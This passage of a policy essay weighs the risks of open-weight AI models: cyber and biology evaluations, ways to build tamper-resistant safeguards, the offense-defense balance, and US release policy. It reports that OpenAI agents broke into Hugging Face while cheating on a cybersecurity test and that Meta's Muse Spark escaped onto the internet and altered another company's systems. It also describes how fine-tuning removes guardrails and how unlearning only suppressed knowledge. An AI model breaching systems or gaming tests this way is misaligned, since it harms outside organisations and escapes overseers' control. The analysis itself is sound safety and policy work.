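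On a test of exploit development, UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3's score at 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models achieved it in an average of 20. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

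However, K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and provides initial access. An attacker who can choose among many targets doesn't need a reliable tool. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately built into it.

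These results make the low 2024 estimate of marginal risk harder to defend for cyberattacks. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the same simulated attack, so K3's ability was not new. But the evaluators tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, while ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. K3 may therefore have added more risk, compared with the closed models that attackers can actually use, than its lower scores suggest.

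There is less evidence on biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct. It also left the safeguards trained into GLM-5.2 in place, so it describes the results as a lower bound. None of these government tests measured how much a 2026 open model with its safeguards removed would help someone in a laboratory. Z.ai and Moonshot have since released newer models.

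### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A safeguard survives publication only if it is part of the weights and hard to remove. One approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous information by deleting material on hazardous topics, such as certain details of virology, from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents this kind of filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. A model that merely refuses to answer still has the knowledge, whereas someone who wants it from a filtered model has to teach the model first.

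Tests on small models support the idea. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained 800-million-parameter models on data that left out selected subjects, then fine-tuned them on the missing material, as an attacker might. The filtered models were strongly resistant to this attack. In further tests on larger models, filtering became more effective relative to a model trained on everything.

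OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biological material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that partial measures achieve little, but it doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI halved those datasets rather than removing them.

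Filtering also can't stop a model from using documents that someone gives it or that it finds through a search engine. OpenAI has found that web browsing substantially improves models' results on tests of biological risk. A filtered model might understand such documents less well, but it could still make some use of them.

The main drawback of removing dangerous knowledge from a model is that useful knowledge is lost with it. Vaccine researchers need much of the virology that a developer would remove. Anthropic points out that developers wanting one version with advanced virology and another without it have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive at the frontier.

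Filtering is probably less suited to cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss usually failed at cyber tasks because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches, rather than a lack of specialist knowledge. If so, improving a model's general ability to write and run software will also make it better at attacks, even if the developer removes every text about hacking from the training data.

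### Training a model to resist change

Another approach keeps the training data and tries to make the finished model hard to alter. During training, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model for harm and adjusts the weights so these attempts fail or become very expensive. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues listed such methods among the new approaches that safe releases would probably need in the future.

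A related technique, unlearning, removes knowledge from a model after training. Roland and colleagues tested one version, called MaxEnt. It appeared to work at first, but after they fine-tuned the model on the dangerous material, it performed almost as well as a model that had never unlearned anything. They concluded that MaxEnt had taught the model to suppress its knowledge without removing it. This was one method tested on small models, so other methods may do better.

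People can damage a model's safeguards by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning broke a model's guardrails and merging a safe model with an unsafe one produced an unsafe model. Thousands of people fine-tune and merge popular open models, and most have no reason to check whether the safeguards still work.

If weights are made resistant to change, a hospital will also find it harder to adapt a downloaded model to its discharge letters. A developer would have to block harmful changes while allowing useful ones, and the two may be technically similar.

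Safeguards in published weights also have to meet a higher standard than those in a closed model. They must withstand every technique that anyone invents for as long as copies of the model remain useful, whereas a closed model's safeguards only have to last until the developer's next repair, which may be days away. The developer of an open-weight model can test its safeguards against the attacks known at release, but cannot strengthen them later in copies that others already hold.

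### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules

Modular training is meant to make a model safer without making it less useful. Roland and colleagues developed their version, GRAM, at the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They add a module for each sensitive subject, made up of a small group of extra weights in every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module learns from the text more often than the general weights do. Much of the dangerous knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete after training.

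A developer could use this method to publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a closed service. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* promotes the method as an answer to the removal of guardrails from public weights. The protection would depend on keeping the modules secret, because anyone who stole the complete version could publish it.

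The researchers first trained a model with 26 million parameters on children's stories about 48 topics. When they deleted the module for one topic, such as aliens, the model predicted stories about that topic almost exactly as badly as a model trained without them.

The researchers then trained an 800-million-parameter model on ordinary text and on four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge nearly as well as filtering the training data had, and was about as resistant to fine-tuning. General performance stayed close to that of a model trained on all the data.

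GRAM's main advantage over filtering is that it takes less computing. It produced five versions of the model in one training run, with about a fifth of the computing that filtering needed for five runs. Because a developer can keep or delete each of GRAM's four modules independently, one run can yield 16 versions. GRAM also worked better than filtering when half the training data had no labels identifying its subject, which is closer to the conditions a real developer would face.

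A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. It trains a model on filtered data and then adds the sensitive knowledge in a small, detachable set of weights. GRAM did better when the researchers combined several subjects or left data unlabelled.

Nobody has shown that modular training works on a frontier model. Roland and colleagues tested models of seven sizes, the largest with 5 billion parameters, compared with about 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. They haven't yet worked out how to teach a model trained this way to follow instructions, which a developer would need to do before most people could use it. Anthropic has not applied the method to any of its commercial models.

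The results improved with model size, but only relative to a baseline of the same size trained on all the data. The researchers checked how early in its training each baseline had reached the same level as the model on the deleted subject. Larger models fell further behind their baselines, but because the larger baselines were also much better, the larger models still knew more about the subject than the smaller ones did. A very large model could therefore lag far behind its baseline on virology and still know enough to be dangerous.

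AISI thinks several safeguards together could meaningfully reduce the risk, though no current approach guarantees safety. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to develop such methods and spread them through its own open models instead of prohibiting open weights. He compares this to America sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The comparison fits the sharing of research better than the protection that results. A safer reactor protects people nearby even if a neighbouring country builds a dangerous one. A filtered American model would do little to stop someone looking for dangerous knowledge if they could download an equally capable Chinese model that still had it.

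## Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more

No current safeguard is certain to keep working once a model's weights are public, so the fifth premise also depends on what defenders can do with an open model. The signatories of the July letter on Microsoft's website say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, while Amodei, in his reply for Anthropic, thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. The answer probably varies by field, because some weaknesses are much easier to fix than others.

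### What makes a weakness easy to repair

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Defenders gain if a fix is possible, someone can develop it quickly, and it is easy to distribute to everyone at risk.

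Software usually does well by these standards. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Locks do badly by the same standards. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. Burglars and landlords could both learn this from his paper, but the only complete remedy was for landlords to pay to replace the whole lock system.

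Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about openness from computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads to its repair. After OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, for example, critics argued that people needed the model to build defences against it. But nobody can fix readers' tendency to believe well-written fake text the way a developer can patch software.

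They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say a researcher should instead ask what the whole field ought to decide. They were writing about research in general. The question is harder for weights, because running a finished model takes much less skill than applying a scientific paper. Publishing weights therefore helps both attackers and defenders who are less skilled.

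### Why better tools can help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that giving attackers and defenders equally good tools for finding software flaws can favor either side, depending on how thoroughly both are searching.

In their simplest model, a system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, at random and independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. Each flaw the attacker finds therefore has a (N − D)/N chance of still being open, and the expected number the attacker can use is:

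usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | About 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | About 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can still use almost everything they find. Once both sides find more than half of the flaws, further improvement leaves attackers with fewer they can use. In software with 100 flaws, a new open model that raised both sides from finding 10 to finding 50 would almost triple the number attackers could use. One that raised both from 50 to 90 would cut that number by almost two-thirds. Defenders therefore have to search most of their own software, because matching attackers' capabilities is not enough to protect them.

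Defenders do much better with a head start. If they find 50 flaws while attackers still find only 10, the attackers can use just five, because defenders have already found and fixed the other five.

In practice the two sides' discoveries would probably overlap, especially if both used the same AI model. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that overlap favours the defender. This is a good argument for open weights, since a defender who runs the same model as attackers can find many of the same flaws and repair them first. But the simple model leaves out new flaws, which companies can add whenever they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would clearly win in the long run if their tools found a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared, but they don't predict when that might happen.

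### Organisations that repair slowly

Most organisations do not repair every flaw they find. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish companies such as Google, which spend heavily on security, from "trailing-edge organizations" that use old software and have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

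Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations have escaped so far because attacking them isn't worth a skilled criminal's time. Suppose an attack on a small company costs $5,000 in skilled labour and brings in $2,000 on average, so the attacker loses money. If AI cuts the labour cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though nothing about the company has changed. AI might also help attackers exploit a flaw sooner after its discovery, in which case a company that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow.

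When criminals steal customers' data from a company, the customers suffer much of the harm and the company is rarely liable for it. The company therefore has less reason to pay for security than would be best for society. Murphy and Stone report that companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack.

This weakens the letter's argument about defence without refuting it. A free model that finds flaws is useful to a company with staff to run it and fix the flaws. Companies without such staff can still benefit if their suppliers use the model, because a customer of Apple or Google gets some of those companies' security with the product. But many organisations also run software of their own that no supplier will repair.

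### Why biology may favour attackers

In biology, Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within about a year of the virus's discovery, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Vaccines take longer to deploy than software patches, which can reach millions of computers overnight, because people have to manufacture, transport and inject every dose.

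Defenders may not be able to undo the harm even if they have a better model than attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for something harmful that a weaker one helped to design. Some viruses also resist vaccination altogether, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is limited evidence for such an important claim, and the report treats how to shift the balance towards safety as an open question.

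The main counter-argument is that knowledge alone isn't enough to make a weapon. Murphy and Stone note that someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, but making a biological weapon requires a laboratory. It also requires materials and practical skill, and the 2025 trial found no clear evidence that AI helped novices finish the core laboratory tasks. Amodei's fear depends on future models helping people overcome these obstacles, which nobody has shown they can do.

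The obstacles also give defenders opportunities to act before an attack. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease and develop drugs that work against many viruses. None of this requires knowing which virus an attacker will choose. These preparations may take years, but defenders can make them before an emergency.

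Amodei still seems right that biology is the harder field to defend. Practical barriers make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't shorten the time needed to protect a population if one does. Defenders could download the same model on the same day as the attacker and still need months or years to use what they learned from it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into companies including Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were.

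Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company's investigators then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, find out which passwords and other credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

The investigators first sent the material to leading closed models through paid interfaces. It was full of real attack commands, and the vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators then switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on Hugging Face's own servers. They finished in hours what the company says would usually take days, without sending the attackers' data or the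 stolen credentials to anyone else.

Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the log and doesn't say which models its monitoring system used, though Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) both wrote that the company also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. OpenAI confirms the main point, that Hugging Face was already containing and reconstructing the intrusion with open models when the two companies made contact. That confirmation is valuable because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, while OpenAI mostly sells closed ones.

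Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. The incident shows that safeguards on closed services can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open model can do the work instead. Hugging Face drew a fairly narrow lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, and added that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

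The incident is weaker evidence that defenders need open models at the frontier. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on short cyber tasks but was good enough to analyse the log. Finding new flaws before an attacker does might require a better model. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* also notes that most companies' security teams lack the hardware and skill that Hugging Face had.

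One successful defence also cannot show which side gains more overall. The attack came from a closed developer's models, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented it. But judging the balance would also require counting the attacks that open models make possible, and many of those attackers would never be identified.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that finding ways to shift the advantage towards defenders is more useful than deciding which side has it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner proposes using the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a frontier model shows what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when they can get a model with the same capability.

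Toner thinks a permanent restriction would fail because any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Governments can watch the few organisations able to train the best models. But to keep people from training a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, they would have to watch more people each year as the necessary computing power shrank. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in its case against extraordinary government controls, similarly notes that nuclear agreements are enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium, while AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

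*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting access blocks good uses along with harmful ones and becomes less practical as the number of developers grows. It recommends that society also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

How much can defenders do in the time available? AISI's estimates from mid-2026 put open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If a defence takes longer than that, the period of exposure is:

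exposure = time to complete the defence − length of the buffer

The first row of the table assumes a month to write a patch and two weeks to install it. The other times are invented but realistic.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposure with a 4-month buffer | Exposure with a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for software that updates promptly | 1.5 months | None | None |
| Patch that an organisation installs at yearly maintenance | Up to 13 months | Up to 9 months | Up to 6 months |
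| New vaccine, including distribution | 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| Replacement of old equipment at a power company | 36 months | 32 months | 29 months |

A buffer of a few months is therefore long enough for well-maintained software but much too short for almost everything else. Even for software, defenders have only two to five months left if the developer spends two months testing the model and deciding which defenders can use it.

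Defenders also face one buffer after another. If a new frontier model reveals another kind of flaw every four months, an organisation that takes 13 months to install a patch will have three newer kinds to fix by the time it has fixed the first.

Still, a short buffer is valuable. In the 100-flaw example, suppose defenders use the buffer to find and repair 80 flaws. If attackers then get a model that finds 50 at random, they can use only 10 of them. If both sides had started together and found 50 each, the attackers could have used 25.

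Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a dangerous capability for a limited time, which is why she values the existing lag between closed and open models. The other is to predict the capability earlier, so that work on defences can start before any model has it. She thought AI's ability to help novices make known viruses was already predictable enough in 2025 to start this work.

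She admits that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very quickly. There might be no buffer if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only people misusing AI, not AI systems escaping human control.

The buffer conflicts with another part of the case for a frontier ecosystem. Huang wants open models at the frontier, and customers benefit when those models catch up quickly. But if open developers shorten the lag by a month, defenders lose a month of the buffer.

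### Trusted access for security teams

A developer can make better use of the buffer by giving defenders its best closed model before anyone else gets something similar. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its Mythos model to test the security of their software and systems. Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike take part, according to IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*.

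Trusted access gives defenders a head start, like the one that left attackers with only five flaws in the 100-flaw example. The benefits can reach many people outside Project Glasswing. If the Linux Foundation's programmers repair a component that millions of servers use, everyone who installs the update is safer.

However, the developer has to choose whom to trust. It can easily justify admitting a large security company or the maintainers of widely used software. A rural hospital with its own ageing booking system is less likely to apply or to be able to use the model, and nobody in the programme is likely to examine that system. Foreign organisations can also lose access if the developer's government orders it, as happened with Mythos 5 in June.

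The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and companies that discover an intruder on a Sunday can't wait for a vendor to vet them. An account approved in advance, with fewer restrictions on security work, might have let the investigators use Claude, but they would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company.

Trusted access is better for finding flaws in important shared software before attackers can, while open models are better for defenders who don't have that access or can't send their data outside their organization. A developer could also do both, giving vetted defenders a model some months before publishing its weights. That would help most with software that defenders can repair in those months, and much less with biology.

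### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, Nvidia announced a group to build open security tools. *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the Hugging Face incident as proof that defenders need advanced systems they can run themselves. Nvidia asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", although Futurum notes that they are not exclusively defensive.

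Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reported that nearly 40 companies had joined the Alliance at its launch, but not Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. The Alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, when NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* described the group's first joint proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI agents to the exchange, which would warn anyone affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them.

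SAFE could help speed up repairs, since a company can't fix a weakness it hasn't heard about. But in early September SAFE was still a draft open for comment, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*.

Members have also contributed many tools. Nvidia's OpenShell restricts what an AI agent can see and do, and Capital One's VulnHunter looks for flaws in code. Mistral published the weights of Shieldstral, a model that screens content for safety. Uber shared parts of a system that monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Some of the tools are older than the Alliance, including Microsoft's PyRIT, which tests AI systems for weaknesses. Nvidia didn't say in its August announcement how many flaws the tools have helped repair or how many attacks they have stopped.

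Most of these contributions are programs built around a model, and they don't depend on anyone publishing frontier weights. Even the specialised models tend to be small. CrowdStrike reports that a version of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model, trained for security work, sorts alerts better than much larger models. If that holds outside the company's own research, defenders could do much of their work without open frontier models.

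The Alliance emphasises that security depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions, logs and guardrails. Krikorian makes a similar point with the example of two developers who build different software around the same open model, one for a scam-call operation and the other for a nurses' advice line. Safeguards in that software can help protect the advice line, but the scammer can choose to leave them out.

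The Alliance's tools will protect only the organisations that install and maintain them. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, just 19% of businesses had given any staff cybersecurity training in the previous year.

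## Rules for releasing capable open models

Defenders need time to prepare for each new capability, so governments also have to decide what developers may publish in the meantime. Proposals range from paying developers for open-weight models to prohibiting them. They differ most in what would happen if a test found a model dangerous.

| Policy | What happens to a model that tests find dangerous |
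|---|---|
| Public support | The developer can publish it, but gets no public money for it |
| Legal protection for careful developers | The developer can publish it, but without the protection |
| Mandatory testing above a capability threshold | The developer has to reduce the danger or, if the law says so, withhold the weights |
| Delayed release | The weights stay private until there is evidence that publishing them is safe enough |
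| Limits on particular models | Some or all users in a country may not use it |
| Prohibition | The test makes no difference, because nobody may publish such weights anyway |

American policy has mostly stayed near the top of this table, although officials considered much stricter measures in July 2026.

### From the first export rule to the July dispute

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied the dangers of publishing model weights. It advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict their release (Venzke, 2024, *NTIA's Balanced Approach*). The Biden administration took a similar approach in January 2025, when it required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration began to rescind that rule on 13 May 2025, according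 to *The open weight paradox*.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more actively. It said they had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It left each developer to decide whether to publish weights, and proposed making it easier for start-ups and universities to get computing power.

A year later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 put this policy under strain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios pointed out that American models had no detailed safety standards yet. Uren (2026) wrote on 24 July in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list. Listing Moonshot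 could therefore make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, but it would not affect copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published a letter opposing a ban on open-weight models. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used such models in their products. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that the signatories called a ban "a tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors wouldn't have to pay. Microsoft and Nvidia published a letter against a ban two days later. Amodei then also rejected a ban, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* summarised his alternative as regulating "the chokepoints": chips, distillation and safety testing.

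By then hardly anyone in the industry was publicly defending a ban, and the debate had shifted to motives. David Sacks had already warned of regulatory capture, and Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute Europe, repeated the charge in November in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the companies' safety worries are "very genuinely held", but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect their lead and are spending huge sums.

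A dispute over a Massachusetts bill offers some evidence about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue developers that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to expose itself to lawsuits. But a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford tests that a start-up can't, so even a sincere proposal could entrench the largest developers. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by exempting models that aren't capable enough to do serious harm, whoever makes them.

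### The August exemption

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary programme for the government to examine certain advanced models up to 30 days before their release. On 4 August officials explained the rules to the leading developers in a closed meeting. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reported that the government would not test open-weight models.

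Other reports made the exemption sound narrower. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasised Chinese models, while *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, emphasised American ones. The exemption most likely covers open-weight models from every country, which would make the accounts compatible. But they all rely on unnamed people, and according to Xinhua the White House did not intend to publish the framework.

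Xinhua adds two details that make the exemption less certain. The programme covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, a phrase that developers and the White House may interpret differently. The government might still examine an open-weight model if its capabilities improved sharply.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended a flexible framework, saying formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They worried that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American developers would make Chinese models look more predictable to customers.

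### What Congress and the White House did next

On 1 September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. The bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, says the bill would require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", and calls this a double standard. The announcements would be fairer, and more useful to American companies, if they also covered the risks of American open models.

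The House committees' November investigation of Chinese models recommended much more support for American ones. Uren welcomed this but thought the investigators were vague about the dangers of Chinese models, since they warned mainly of risks that ordinary security tests might miss. The companies the investigators questioned were already taking precautions. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, said it treats all model output as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model files.

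The two committee chairmen also urged the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration was separately considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

On 24 November a White House official said the administration had a "clear and long-standing policy" of strong support for open-weight models. The day before, Nvidia's board had announced that it would reinstate Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had intervened in the board's decision, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. The official's statement doesn't rule out limits on Chinese models, because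 a government could easily support domestic open-weight models while restricting foreign ones.

### Public money for open models

Simon Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment. The government would publish performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed payment to American laboratories that deliver an open-weight model meeting them. It would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the laboratory.

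Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and the developer expects to earn only $1.2 billion from it, because other hosts can sell access to the same weights. Investors would refuse to fund it. If the government promised $1 billion for a model that met its criteria, the developer could expect a profit of $200 million. The government would pay nothing for a model that failed the safety criteria, so the developer would have a strong reason to be careful.

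Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. He also proposes that federal agencies prefer secure American open models wherever they need to customise a model or run it themselves. The House investigators recommend public computing power, shared testing facilities, federal purchasing, and perhaps a prize competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The House investigators and Hedlin both want American open developers to be able to legally train on the outputs of the best closed models. Hedlin suggests that closed laboratories sell the rights, which could make up for some of the income they lose to copying. But a closed laboratory would sell only if the payment exceeded the sales it expected to lose to a stronger rival, and most open developers have little money, so the government might have to pay for the rights as well.

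Public support would help the pairing of closed and open models more than the other policies would, because it pays for open models, which markets fund less reliably than closed ones. Its safety criteria would apply only to developers that wanted the money. If it brought open models closer to the frontier, defenders would also have less time to prepare.

### Legal protection in return for care

Public Knowledge (2024), an American consumer-rights group, discussed a certification and testing "safe harbor" for open models, a rule that would protect developers from certain legal claims if they met set conditions. Suppose criminals use an open model to steal $50 million from a hospital, and the hospital sues the model's developer. Without a safe harbor, a developer that tested the model thoroughly might have to pay as much as one that never tested it. If passing certified tests protected developers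 from such claims, they could publish weights with less fear of ruinous liability for someone else's crime.

The protection matters most to developers who could realistically be sued. A laboratory in Beijing with no American assets has little to fear from an American court, so it gains little by passing the tests. The rule also shifts costs to victims. The hospital might recover nothing if the thieves had disappeared and the developer had a certificate.

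### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a different safe harbour, from antitrust law. The leading laboratories want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, but agreements between rivals can break antitrust law. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers can't let researchers simply contact their counterparts at another laboratory about a security problem.

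The institute would give laboratories this legal room under three conditions:

- A laboratory that claims the protection has to release open-weight versions of its models, and these have to be capable ones.
- The releases have to follow a predictable schedule, so that other companies can plan products around them. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are unpredictable.
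- Each model has to pass an independent risk evaluation before the laboratory publishes its weights.

The trade would be voluntary. Laboratories that accepted it would keep their best models closed, and the public would get a regular supply of American open models. The proposal therefore comes closest to writing Nadella's pairing of closed and open models into law.

The schedule would be hard to set. In the earlier example, a closed model earned $500 million a month while it led and $100 million a month after an open model matched it. Suppose a Chinese open model will match it after six months whatever the laboratory does. If the laboratory has to publish weights of equal capability, who benefits depends on the publication date.

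| Month of the American release | Income the laboratory gives up | What users gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.2 billion | Free weights three months earlier |
| 6 | None | An American alternative to the Chinese model on the same day |
| 12 | None | A model that probably trails newer Chinese ones |

If a laboratory waits until it would lose nothing by releasing a model, the release may come too late to attract many users, unless they strongly prefer American models. The laboratory would lose less by releasing a smaller or weaker version, but that version would also compete less well with Chinese models. The effect of a release rule depends heavily on who decides which models count as "capable".

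Another difficulty is that a laboratory that would rather not publish its model has no reason to want it to pass the evaluations. If every strong model failed on biology, say, the laboratories could cooperate under the safe harbour indefinitely and publish nothing. Congress could end the protection for any laboratory that hadn't released a model within 18 months, but evaluators would then be under pressure to pass models that should fail.

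### Testing by capability

The exemption for open models seems hard to justify on safety grounds. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, version 1.2. Under the August rules, publishing the weights would have exempted the newer model from government testing, even though it would also have made any fault harder to repair.

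One objection is that such tests are pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too, which is true but doesn't make open and closed models equally easy to control. A better reply is that evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves before testing, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. Such a test measures the capabilities an attacker would have, and it would be harder for an open model to pass than one run with the safeguards in place.

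Developers can currently choose whether to evaluate a model before releasing its weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, policy researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The researchers want common standards that set clear thresholds for publishing weights.

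In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and disclose their risk assessments before each release. Independent auditors would check every six months whether developers were following their plans, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through certain means, such as a cyberattack. It would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models.

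A law like this has to define which models are powerful enough to cover, and each definition used so far leaves out something important.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
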